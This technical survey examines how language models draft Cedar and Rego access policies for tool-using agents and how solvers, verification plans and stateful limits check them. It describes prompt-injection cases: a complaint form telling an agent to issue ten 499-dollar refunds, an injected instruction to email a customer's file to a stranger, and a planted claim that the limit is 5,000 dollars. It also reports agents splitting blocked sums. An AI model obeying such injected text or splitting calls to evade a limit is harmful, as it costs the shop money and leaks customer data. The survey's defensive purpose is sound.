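| `context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 500` | The validator rejects it because a call may omit `fee`. |
| the `team` tag equals `"support"` and also equals `"returns"` | The solver reports that the policy can never allow anything. |
| the `team` tag equals `"support"` and `context.input.amount <= 500` | The draft passes. |

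The last draft repeats the shop's original mistake, so a customer can again receive 5,500 dollars. This draft conflicts only with the manager's sentence, which neither the validator nor the solver receives. The other three drafts conflict with the schema or with themselves, so a program can detect their errors without that sentence.

Errors of this kind can be hard for people to spot too. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a company that lets its finance managers issue payments during business hours, provided that either the invoice has been approved or the manager is on the corporate network. A plausible first draft has one permit for approved invoices during business hours and another for requests from the corporate network. The second permit omits the business-hours condition, so a manager on the corporate network can issue a payment at midnight. Both permits are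 valid, and each allows some requests and denies others.

AWS writes in a post that its loop significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies. The post describes no test set and gives no error rate with or without the loop, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is or which errors the loop reduces.

Studies of other systems give a rough idea of what validation can contribute. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a requirement and a schema for each of 375 scenarios and asked for one draft. Astra's drafts were valid Cedar in 97.87 percent of cases and Opus's in all of them, but only 33.60 percent of Astra's drafts and 30.67 percent of Opus's passed every check on whether they matched the requirement's meaning. Validation can correct almost nothing in drafts like these, but it can do more for small models. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open-weight model,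 produced valid policies in only 45.07 percent of the same scenarios, even with a prompt that explained Cedar's syntax.

None of these studies counted how many of the remaining errors a solver's general checks would find. Those checks would find a contradiction or an unconditional permit, but not the midnight payment.

### Checks made from the requirement itself

Catching the midnight payment requires checking the draft against the requirement, which a second language model could do. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use this approach on a company's existing agent prompt, tool descriptions and written policies. Gemini 3 Pro drafts the policies. A "hard critic" then runs Cedar's tools to find invalid, vacuous and conflicting rules, and sends errors back up to three times. A "soft critic", made of two calls to the smaller Gemini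 2.5 Flash, judges whether the draft matches the source text. The soft critic could detect a missing delivery fee, but it could also misread the sentence as the first model did, so its approval does not prove that the policy matches the requirement.

AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, instead turns the requirement into statements that a solver can check, and does so before a model writes the policy. It calls these statements a verification plan. A floor is a small Cedar policy describing requests that the final policy must allow. A ceiling is a policy describing the most that the final policy may allow. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows within one combination of principal type, action and resource type, then P satisfies the plan when

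F ⊆ A(P) ⊆ C

for every floor F and every ceiling C. Each half is a run of the implies analysis. A plan can also contain a request set from which the policy must allow at least one request, which rules out a policy that blocks a whole task.

AutoCedar builds the plan from small pieces. Suppose the shop's document has three sentences: support workers may issue refunds, no refund may exceed 500 dollars including the delivery fee, and anything else is denied.

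1. A program splits the document into sentences and labels each one, so that every later piece can refer to its source.
2. A model proposes a map of the sentences. The first grants access, the second restricts every way of getting a refund, and the third makes the list of grants complete.
3. For each condition, the model writes one permit that expresses that condition alone. The second sentence becomes a permit for refunds with a total of at most 500.
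4. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects the map and each permit.
5. A program calculates the plan. The floor combines the grant with the restriction, so it contains refunds by support workers up to 500 dollars in total. Because the list of grants is complete, the ceiling is the same set.
6. The model writes the final policy, and the solver checks it against the plan.

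If the draft caps only `amount`, it allows refunds outside the ceiling. The model then receives an instruction to tighten the policy and an example of a refund the draft wrongly allows. If the draft denies something in the floor, the model receives an instruction to loosen the policy. The plan stays fixed throughout. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns no policy.

To test this last step, Vatsa and colleagues made CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that each come with a schema and a ready-made plan. Seventy-nine tasks alter one of eight official Cedar examples, for instance by adding a role. The researchers wrote the other 142 by hand, on topics such as delegation, revocation and emergency access. Working with AutoCedar, both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the plan on all 221 tasks. GPT-5.5 took 1.67 attempts on average and cost about 4 cents a task, while Haiku took 2.51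 attempts and cost about 2 cents.

The loop runs until the draft passes the same plan that decides the score, which makes a perfect score less impressive. A comparison on 100 of the tasks, in which the researchers varied the feedback, is more informative. GPT-5.5 passed 85 in a single attempt with only the schema and the description. It passed 94 in a loop with the ordinary output of Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's messages.

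Zhou and colleagues found a larger effect in a harder test. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that they had trained on Cedar wrote policies that passed the plan in 42.93 percent of their 375 scenarios. When they gave it the failed checks and the solver's counterexamples, one revision raised the figure to 64.00 percent and a second raised it to 67.73 percent. When they told it only that its policy had failed, one revision raised the figure to 45.33 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the content of the feedback rather than the extra attempt.

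### When the plan is wrong

A plan is a property that somebody has to write, so the earlier objection that verification only moves the problem applies here too. Vatsa and colleagues measured how much of the problem remains. To get policies whose correctness did not depend on AutoCedar, they started from structured specifications in 43 application areas. An ordinary program compiled each specification into a reference policy, and a language model rewrote it as an English requirement, giving 200 cases.

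The researchers then compared AutoCedar with direct generation, in which the model writes the policy from the English in one go. Both used GPT-6-Luna and received the same schema, and neither had access to the reference policy. A policy counted as correct only if the solver proved that it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy.

| Result on 200 cases | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
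|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference policy | 132 | 178 |
| Different from the reference policy | 68 | 19 |
| No policy returned | 0 | 3 |

All 197 of AutoCedar's finished policies satisfied their plans, but 19 of them (9.6 percent) were still wrong because their plans were wrong. The final step can hardly introduce an error of its own because, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, joining AutoCedar's floors together already produces a policy that passes the plan. For the plans that AutoCedar calculates itself, nearly all the difficulty is in getting the small permits and the map right.

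A wrong plan can also turn a correct draft into a wrong policy. Suppose the reviewer approves `context.input.amount <= 500` as the meaning of the shop's second sentence. The floor then includes a refund with an amount of 500 and a fee of 5,000. If the model drafts a policy that correctly limits the total, the solver finds that it denies this refund, and the model is told to loosen the policy. AutoCedar's message also tells the model to return a suspected conflict in the plan for review, but this helps only if the model suspects one.

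The 9.6 percent may be too low for real documents, because the English in these cases came from complete specifications and so was more explicit than most companies' rules. But careful people might reject wrong permits that a model would approve. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

The AutoCedar evaluation included three real sets of requirements, for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. No reference policies exist for these, so 316 requests with expected decisions were derived from other researchers' annotations. Each method also had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. The 46 requests that AutoCedar's schemas could not express also count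 as failures. Checking a few hundred requests is a weaker test than proving two policies equivalent.

The schema deserves its own review. In the researchers' running example, a musician lets members of her band download an album. If the schema only gives each user a role, such as "band member", the policy would let members of any band download it. A schema that links each album to a band and each band to its members can express the right rule. Once a reviewer has approved the role-based schema, no later check can reveal the error, because the solver checks only what the schema can describe.

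### Training a model on the solver's answers

AutoCedar needs the plan, the solver and several model calls for every policy. Zhou and colleagues asked whether they could instead use the same checks to train a small model to write correct policies on the first attempt. They built a dataset of 5,800 scenarios in 44 domains. For each scenario, a program sampled some rules, GPT-5.5 described them in English, and AutoCedar produced a schema, a plan and a policy that satisfied the plan.

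Training had two stages. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the verified policies for 4,386 scenarios. The second was reinforcement learning on another 1,039. The model writes eight policies for the same requirement, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes the whole plan and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better-than-average policies more likely, using the advantage

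A = (r − r̄) / (s + δ)

where r is the policy's reward, r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the eight, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight pass, each of those gets an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that requirement. With this plain method, 38.57 percent of the smaller model's groups and 33.06 percent of the larger model's contained no success.

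The researchers' best variant, RAISE-OC, uses those groups to find the checks that attempts failed most often. It adds each check's description, and a counterexample if there is one, to the prompt as a hint. The model then writes eight new policies with the hints. Training on these directly would teach the model to do well when it has hints, which it won't have later, so RAISE-OC multiplies each word's contribution by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with the hint. A word with a probability of 90 percent with the hint and 9 percent without it counts one-tenth as much as it otherwise would.

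| Model | Valid Cedar (%) | Passes the whole plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, untrained on this data | 97.87 | 33.60 |
| Claude Opus 5, untrained on this data | 100.00 | 30.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 45.07 | 2.67 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 99.20 | 42.93 |
| after RAISE-OC | 99.20 | 46.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 79.73 | 28.80 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 99.73 | 46.40 |
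| after RAISE-OC | 99.73 | 48.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. The solver's hints added 4.00 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.60 for the larger, or 15 and 6 more scenarios out of 375. The researchers trained each model only once, so they acknowledge that margins this small could partly be due to chance. Five other ways of using the solver's output as a training signal added at most 0.80 points.

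On CedarBench, which the researchers kept out of training, the trained models passed 43.44 and 52.49 percent of the plans. Roughly a third of their policies there were not valid Cedar, compared with under 1 percent on familiar domains. A company can narrow that gap by training a model on its own schema. The researchers invented an organisation with six actions and trained the smaller model on 1,024 of its rule combinations. The model's success rate on 256 new combinations rose from 7.81 to 94.92 percent. The shop has only two policies and doesn't need a thousand training cases, but a large company might.

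### What counts as correct

The evaluation of AutoCedar's 200 cases uses the strictest standard in these studies, because a solver compares each policy with a reference policy on every possible request. The other results depend on weaker standards, and each standard favours certain systems.

Zhou and colleagues grade policies with plans that AutoCedar and GPT-5.5 generated, and a model or a person reviewed only a sample of the scenarios. The trained models learned from plans made the same way. The researchers acknowledge that these models may have learned how this pipeline reads an ambiguous sentence, so their lead over Astra and Opus may partly reflect familiarity with the grader. GPT-5.5's own score supports this explanation. It passed 38.13 percent of the test plans, more than either newer model, and about 46 percent counting only its valid policies. Comparing only valid policies is imperfect,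 because a model's valid policies may come from the easier scenarios.

Faulty plans probably don't explain most of the failures. AutoCedar's plans excluded the correct policy in about a tenth of the 200 cases. Even if RAISE's plans did so twice as often, a model that wrote policies perfectly would still pass about 80 percent, far more than the third that Astra and Opus passed.

Automatically generated tests are a looser standard. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe a system that extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each English statement, checks these against a list of allowed values, then has Claude write the policy in Rego. A policy counts as correct if it compiles, passes a style checker and passes generated tests of requests that it should allow and deny. Of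 372 statements, direct generation got 57 fully right (15.3 percent) and the system got 187 (50.3 percent).

Of the system's 130 additional successes, 117 came from statements for which direct generation produced no Rego to test. Direct generation produced Rego for only 77 statements and was right on 57 of them, while the system was right on 70 of the same 77. The 15.3 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a policy from a language model is wrong.

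The system also adapts the tests to the code they are supposed to test. If a test request should succeed, the system reads the generated rule and fills in the fields the rule requires. If a request should fail but satisfies the rule, the system changes it until it fails. For the shop's faulty policy, a test might expect Deny for an amount of 500 with a fee of 5,000. The policy allows that request, so the system could raise the amount to 600, which the policy would deny, passing the test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that their measure falls short of agreement with the original intent, and they plan to separate test writing from policy writing.

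Counting blocked calls is the weakest standard for judging a generated policy. Mondl and colleagues used MedAgentBench, in which agents carry out tasks in electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had written a safety policy of 88 rules for it and coded checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues put the whole policy through their pipeline and also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe further limits from Hong and colleagues' code. They then replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many Cedar would have blocked.

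In the three versions of the experiment, Cedar blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 runs of ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to write to a record. The researchers take these high rates as evidence that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded checks do. They may be right, but a policy that forbade all writing would have blocked every one of these runs. The study has no reference policies and doesn't measure whether agents could still finish their work. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, forbid writing unless the agent has restated who the patient is and the user has confirmed. If no user was there to confirm in the recorded runs, those rules would have blocked correct entries along with wrong ones.

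Vatsa and colleagues also had fourteen participants compare excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones and judge which handled a given request better. The participants chose AutoCedar in 82 of 98 answers. This suggests that people can see some of the differences, but preferring one policy to another doesn't establish that either is correct.

| Standard | Study | Direct generation | With the method | Weakness of the standard |
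|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to a reference policy | Vatsa and colleagues, 200 cases | 66.0% | 89.0% | The English is unusually explicit |
| A plan supplied with the task | Vatsa and colleagues, 100 CedarBench tasks | 85% | 100% | The loop stops when the policy passes |
| A generated plan that the model doesn't see | Zhou and colleagues, 375 scenarios | 33.6% and 30.7% | 46.9% and 48.0% | The trained models learned from similar plans |
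| Generated tests | Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 372 statements | 15.3% | 50.3% | The system adjusts tests to fit the code |
| Blocked runs | Mondl and colleagues, runs of ordinary tasks that tried to write | not measured | 94% to 100% | Too much strictness raises the score |

The percentages in different rows can't be compared with one another.

### Too much access and too little

Where the studies separate the two kinds of error, models grant too much access more often than too little. Of AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies, 16 allowed requests that the reference policy denied, 2 denied requests that it allowed, and 1 did both. Vatsa and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the 68 wrong policies from direct generation.

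Zhou and colleagues report how often policies failed each kind of check:

| Model | Failed checks against too much access (%) | Failed checks against too little access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7 | 20.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after RAISE-OC | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after RAISE-OC | 23.2 | 14.8 |

When a language model writes an overly permissive policy, the most likely cause is that it dropped a condition. A permit with one fewer condition allows more requests, and it still parses and validates. People are also less likely to report this kind of error.

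In the Rego study, direct generation omitted the condition that a record must belong to the user in 3 of the 5 policies that required it, and the condition on a record's status in 4 of 9. It also wrote no working deny rule for 5 of 8 prohibitions. The full system included both conditions wherever they were required and missed one prohibition. The groups are so small that one policy changes a result by 11 to 20 percentage points. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had built checks for ownership and status into their system, so its perfect scores on those conditions mainly show that the checks worked.

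A missing prohibition does no harm unless another rule grants the access. If the shop's model left out "trainees may not issue refunds", Cedar would still stop trainees outside the support team from issuing refunds. But if the shop added a trainee to the team, Cedar would let that trainee issue them.

By contrast, the policies that Mondl and colleagues published permit every action in their first rule and forbid particular actions in the others, so any prohibition the model overlooks leaves a gap. Comments in the files record corrections to rules that were too loose or too strict. An earlier rule listed forbidden purposes for reading patient data, so it accepted any purpose not on the list. The current rule accepts only "patient care". Another early rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for urgency, although the source text allowed such orders. Its replacement forbids the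 priorities `urgent`, `stat`, `STAT`, `asap` and `ASAP` unless the user asked for them, but its patterns don't match `URGENT`.

The chance of at least one error grows with the size of the policy set. In AutoCedar's reference cases, 17 of 197 finished policies, or 8.6 percent, allowed something they shouldn't have. If the shop had ten permits, each with an independent 8.6 percent chance of such an error, the chance that at least one was too permissive would be 1 − 0.914¹⁰, or about 59 percent. A forbid overrides any permit, so the manager could write one by hand for refunds above 1,000 dollars, with range checks so that it can't fail, and let the model draft only permits. The model's permits could still let the wrong people issue refunds, but they couldn't allow any single refund above 1,000 dollars.

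## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Suppose a customer's complaint form contains an instruction to issue ten refunds of 499 dollars, and the shop's agent follows it. Cedar receives ten separate requests, each with an `amount` of 499 and a `fee` of 0. Every request satisfies the permit and stays within the 500-dollar limit, so Cedar allows all ten, and the customer receives 4,990 dollars. This can also happen without an attacker. If the agent first requests 4,990 dollars in one call, the gateway returns an error, and the model may split the sum to finish its task.

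Policy analysis doesn't reveal the problem, because the shop has no way to ask the solver about ten refunds together.

The order of calls can matter as well. Maya's agent opens customers' files to check delivery addresses and sends emails to tell customers about their refunds, so the shop permits both calls. An injected instruction could make the agent open one customer's file and then email the contents to a stranger. The same two calls in the opposite order would not leak the file, since the model would write the email before it had the contents. Always denying either call would stop ordinary work.

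Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a gate that gives only a yes or no. Their example is a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one server. Access control lets the agent read the key because it has a good reason to, but nothing then stops it from sending the key elsewhere. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data and tracking the labels as a program uses the data. This tracking is difficult with language models because nobody can tell which inputs influenced an output. To be safe, a system has to give each output the labels of everything the model has read, so before long every output carries every label.

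### Passing the history as context

The shop's own software can keep a record of earlier calls and send Cedar the relevant part with each request. Suppose the shop wants each support worker's agent to refund at most 1,000 dollars a day. Its software adds up the day's refunds and puts the sum in a context field called `refundedToday`, outside `context.input`, where the model's arguments go. The forbid becomes:

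```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has refundedToday &&
  context.refundedToday >= 0 && context.refundedToday <= 1000 &&
  context.input has fee &&
  context.input.amount >= 0 && context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.input.fee >= 0 && context.input.fee <= 500 &&
  context.refundedToday + context.input.amount + context.input.fee <= 1000
};
```

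Two refunds of 499 dollars bring the total to 998 dollars. A third would bring it to 1,497 dollars, so Cedar denies it.

The SMT solver can still analyse this policy, because it treats `refundedToday` as an unknown number. It can prove that whenever Cedar allows a refund, the recorded total plus the new refund is at most 1,000. The limit on the whole day follows by induction, because the total starts at 0 and each allowed refund leaves it at most 1,000.

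That argument holds only if the total is correct, so the shop's software has to count every refund, attribute each one to the right worker, reset the count only at midnight, and keep it when the server restarts. No theorem about Cedar covers this software. If it counts `amount` and omits `fee`, the solver's proof still holds for each request, but customers can receive more than 1,000 dollars.

A flag can deal with the leaked file. The software sets `readCustomerFile` to true before it hands a file to the model, and the shop adds this policy:

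```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context has readCustomerFile && !context.readCustomerFile };
```

This is safe, but it stops the agent from emailing a customer after opening that customer's file. The shop could instead pass the address from that customer's record and allow emails only to that address, then block all emails once the agent opens a second customer's file. It would also need a similar rule for every other tool that can send text out of the shop, such as one that adds a note to a parcel. If the agent keeps a memory between conversations, the flag has to last as long as the memory.

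### When two calls run at once

Many agents can issue several tool calls in one step. For example, an agent might send two $499 refund calls together when the recorded total is $499.

1. The gateway reads the total for one call and gets 499.
2. Before that refund finishes, the gateway reads the total for the other call and also gets 499.
3. Cedar computes 499 + 499 = 998 for each call and allows both.
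4. The customers receive 998 dollars more, and the day's total is 1,497.

Cedar decided both requests correctly, but the total in one of them was out of date by the time the tool paid. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats such stale authorization as the central consistency problem, and uses Cedar as an example of policies over data supplied with the request. Simultaneous calls are less of a problem for the customer-file flag, because an agent that opens its first file and sends an email in the same step wrote the email before seeing the file.

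The shop could handle one refund at a time for each worker, from reading the total to recording the new total. Or its database could check the limit and add the refund to the total in one indivisible step, before the tool pays. The database then enforces the limit, and the Cedar policy is a second check.

Recording the refund before paying it means that a failed payment still uses up part of the day's limit. Recording it afterwards is worse, because a crash between the payment and the record leaves the refund out of the total.

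If a refund succeeds but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may see a timeout and request the same refund again. Single-use tokens issued for each request don't prevent this, because the repeated request gets its own valid token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) reports, from 10,152 recorded agent runs, that uncertain outcomes frequently led agents to repeat equivalent calls. The proposed remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the underlying authorization instead of individual tokens. A daily limit wouldn't help the shop if the agent refunded the same 45-dollar kettle twice. The shop would need a limit of one refund per order.

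Human approvals can go out of date in the same way. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, an approval did not cover what the agent did, and in 5 it stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change should check the approval, or use it up, in the same indivisible step. None of the five models tested could do this reliably on its own. When nothing notified the models that an approval had changed, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have looked up the change.

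### When calls change the permissions

The running total changes from call to call, but the teams and policies stay the same. Now suppose the shop gives its agent tools for creating accounts and adding workers to teams, and a manager asks whether any series of calls could let a warehouse worker issue refunds. Cedar's solver considers every possible entity store, including one in which the warehouse worker belongs to the support team, but it has no information about which stores the tools could produce.

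Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied a general form of this question in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They represented permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands test whether certain cells contain certain rights, then change the table by entering or deleting rights or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some series of commands can enter it into a cell that didn't contain it.

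Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. They showed how to imitate any such machine with permissions:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
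2. A subject has a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell.
3. The subject for the cell under the machine's reading head also has a right that stands for the machine's current state.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for these rights and replaces them. If the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always tell whether a right leaks could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

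In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper but confirmed that the general problem is undecidable. One error was in the proof that a program can decide the special case in which each command performs only one operation. The proof ignored deletions, but a leak may depend on one, because a right can't enter a cell that already contains it. Tripunitara and Li supplied a corrected proof.

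Tripunitara and Li also question the 1976 definition of a leak, under which a right leaks when it enters a cell that didn't contain it a moment earlier. If Maya has the right to issue refunds and an administrator removes it at noon and restores it at two, the restoration counts as a leak. They prefer to compare each cell with the starting table, where Maya already had the right. The problem remains undecidable under that definition.

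Particular systems may still be analysable despite this result, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. If no command can create subjects or objects, a program can always find the answer, though possibly very slowly. Analysis of a fixed Cedar policy set is decidable because it concerns one decision, and evaluating a policy changes nothing. The shop can keep that advantage by denying its agent every tool that edits accounts, teams or policies.

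### Permissions that run out

A policy language can also keep the call history itself, as AWS's Dogwood does. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes sequences of tool calls, and a new call goes through only if the earlier calls plus the new one could begin an allowed sequence. A policy can also store values from earlier calls, so the shop could require that an email sent after a file lookup go to that file's customer.

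Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, put proofs behind a language of this kind. An Agenra permission has a limited number of uses. For the kettle refund, it might look like this:

```
refund.pay("A17") {
  args: [order, amount, fee]
  quota: 1
  where: { amount: range(0, 450), fee: range(0, 50) }
}
```

The application installs the permissions before the agent starts its task. A program written in Lean then checks each call. It goes through the permissions in order and deducts a use from the first one that matches and has uses left. Each call needs a permission from each of two lists, one for the user and one for the application. The program deducts the use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool call fails.

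Widening a permit can never turn an Allow into a Deny in Cedar, but it can in Agenra, where permissions can run out. Suppose a customer's kettle and toaster both arrived broken, and the list allows one refund for the toaster, followed by one for the kettle. If somebody then widens the toaster permission to cover either item, a kettle refund can use it up, and a later toaster refund is denied.

| Refunds the agent requests | Before the change | After the change |
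|---|---|---|
| toaster, then kettle | allows both | allows both |
| kettle, then toaster | allows both | allows the kettle, denies the toaster |
| kettle, then kettle again | denies the second | allows both |

After the change, the kettle refund uses up the widened permission because it comes first on the list. The remaining permission covers only the kettle, so the toaster refund fails and a second kettle refund succeeds.

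A better way of choosing permissions can't remove this problem entirely, because the program can't know which call will come next. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, each can be used once, and the agent first requests A. If the program uses the first permission, a later call for B fails, and if it uses the second, a later call for C fails. Barth and Mitchell proved this for digital-rights licences in 2006, and Shivakumar and colleagues checked it in Lean.

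### Comparing old and new permissions

Agenra extends the question of Cedar's implies analysis from single requests to whole series of calls. If Adm(P) is the set of series that the permissions P allow from a fresh start, a change from P to P′ keeps every old workflow when

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

The series can be of any length, so a program can't simply try them all. Shivakumar and colleagues use a simulation, a relation that pairs states of the old permissions with states of the new ones. A state records how often the agent has used each permission. The relation has to satisfy two conditions:

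- It contains the pair of starting states.
- For any pair in the relation, if the old permissions can pay for a call, the new ones can too, and the resulting states are also a pair in the relation.

If such a relation exists, the new permissions allow every series of calls that the old ones allow. The widened toaster permission fails the test after one call, because once the agent has refunded the kettle, the old permissions still allow it to pay for the toaster and the new ones don't.

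Raising a limit is always safe for old workflows. Suppose the old list charges permission j for some call. The new list charges either j or an earlier matching permission k. It charges k only if the old list has already used up k, so after the charge the new list has at least as many uses of k left as the old one. Adding a permission at the end of the list is also safe, as is swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For other changes, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the proposal can't produce a false certificate.

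Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test this, 21 of which preserved every workflow. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. It also certified a real change to the open-source app builder Dyad that raised its agent's free-message limit from five to ten. Checking a change took about a tenth of a second.

A certificate doesn't mean that the new permissions are safe. For example, raising the limit on kettle refunds from one to two keeps every old workflow but also lets the agent pay twice.

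### What Agenra can't check

Agenra deals with the leaked file by tracking stored results. When the agent sends an email, it passes references to the results of earlier calls, so the Lean program can determine where the body came from and what labels it carries. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example policy, the email must contain the output of a tool that removes private fields, and the recipient's address must come from a particular directory lookup, so the model can't write the email itself. The first version of this policy omitted the rule about the body's origin, so Agenra correctly enforced a policy that let an agent send unrelated public text instead.

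The researchers also tested agents on this task with no protection, with a check they had written by hand, and with Agenra. Under attack, an unprotected agent using the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and one using Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Neither agent sent the report with either form of protection. The attacks still disrupted the protected agents' work, and with either protection Qwen finished its task in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20. Agenra blocked no more of these attacks than the handwritten check, but it has the advantage that a program can analyse its rules when somebody changes them.

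The proofs assume that calls run one at a time, which Agenra enforces with a lock, and that outside services would return the same results under the old and new permissions. The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools. The tools' declarations must also be correct. When the researchers registered a tool that deletes several items but declared fewer deletions than it performed, Agenra allowed the undeclared deletion.

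The limits also have the wrong scope for the shop. They count uses within one task and have no daily reset, so a customer who files ten complaints could start ten tasks, each with fresh limits. They also count refunds rather than dollars. The published conditions test one argument at a time, so the shop can cap `amount` at 450 and `fee` at 50 but can't cap their sum.

### Policies that a model updates

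Progent addresses a different weakness of a fixed policy set, which is that it allows more than any one task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules much like Cedar's, with the same treatment of forbids and of calls that no rule allows. Each rule covers one tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The difference is that a language model writes a policy for each task and updates it while the agent works. Maya's kettle refund might proceed like this:

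1. Maya asks for a refund on order A17. The model sees her request and the list of tools, and writes a policy that allows only a lookup of that order.
2. The agent looks up the order, which cost 40 dollars plus a 5-dollar delivery fee.
3. The model decides whether the policy may need an update. At this point it sees the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence the decision.
4. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy that also allows a refund of 40 dollars plus 5 on order A17.
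5. An SMT solver compares the two policies. The new one allows a call that the old one didn't, so Progent requires approval. If the new policy had only removed calls, Progent would have applied it automatically.

Suppose the complaint form contains a claim that the limit is now 5,000 dollars, and the model proposes a policy based on that claim. The solver detects that the proposed policy allows more than the current one, and the approver can refuse it. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, every update from P to P′ without approval satisfies A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

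On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages and other data, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. On another benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agents and wrote the policies. These figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper. Christodorescu and colleagues cite earlier AgentDojo figures of 41.2 and 2.2 percent.

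The reduction came from policies that GPT-4o happened to write well, not from the guarantee. Shi and colleagues configured the approver to accept every expansion, to simulate a careless user, so the solver's findings blocked nothing. Even the first policy of each task, with no updates, reduced the share to 2.5 percent. When the approver refused every expansion, the share was slightly below 1.0 percent. It was 0 with a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be careful and never to let the agent send money to just anyone.

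Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, which makes review practical, but the guarantee depends on the reviewer noticing a bad request among the good ones. The guarantee is also relative to the first policy, which a model writes and Progent accepts without review by default. If that policy allows refunds of any amount on any order, every later policy can allow them too without violating monotonic confinement.

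Fixed rules written by people are a firmer limit, because Progent checks them before the model's policy, and the model can't undo a forbid among them. But any call that the fixed rules don't mention goes on to the model's policy, so the combined policies can allow calls that the fixed rules don't, contrary to what Shi and colleagues claim. The shop would therefore have to forbid large refunds explicitly in its fixed rules.

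Progent's rules don't count calls either. Once the policy allows the 45-dollar refund, the agent can request it ten times. The model could remove the permission after the first refund. But Shi and colleagues give sending emails and writing files as examples of calls that need no policy update, and the model may treat a refund the same way.

### The three designs compared

| | Cedar with history in the context | Agenra | Progent |
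|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers have proved | Properties of Cedar's decisions and of the analysis, in Lean | Properties of the program that checks calls and of the test for changes, in Lean | That updates without approval add no calls, in a short written argument |
| What the shop has to trust | The software that keeps the total or flag | The Python code, the tools' declarations and the labels | The solver and its input, the first policy and the approver |
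| Ten refunds of 499 dollars | A daily limit in dollars stops the third | A limit on the number of refunds stops them within one task | Allows them if the policy allows one |
| Emailing a customer's file | A flag blocks emails after the agent opens a file | Tracks which stored results go into the email | Can restrict the recipient, if the model writes such a rule |
| Two calls at once | The shop has to prevent out-of-date totals | A lock makes calls run one at a time | No totals that could go out of date |

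The shop can combine parts of these designs without leaving Cedar. A person writes the forbid policy with the daily total, and a model drafts a narrow permit for each task. Cedar's implies analysis then checks whether the new permits allow anything that the old ones didn't. Unlike Progent's comparison, this analysis uses a translation backed by Lean proofs. When the new permits allow more, Maya receives a request to approve 45 dollars on order A17, which she can compare with the order on her screen.
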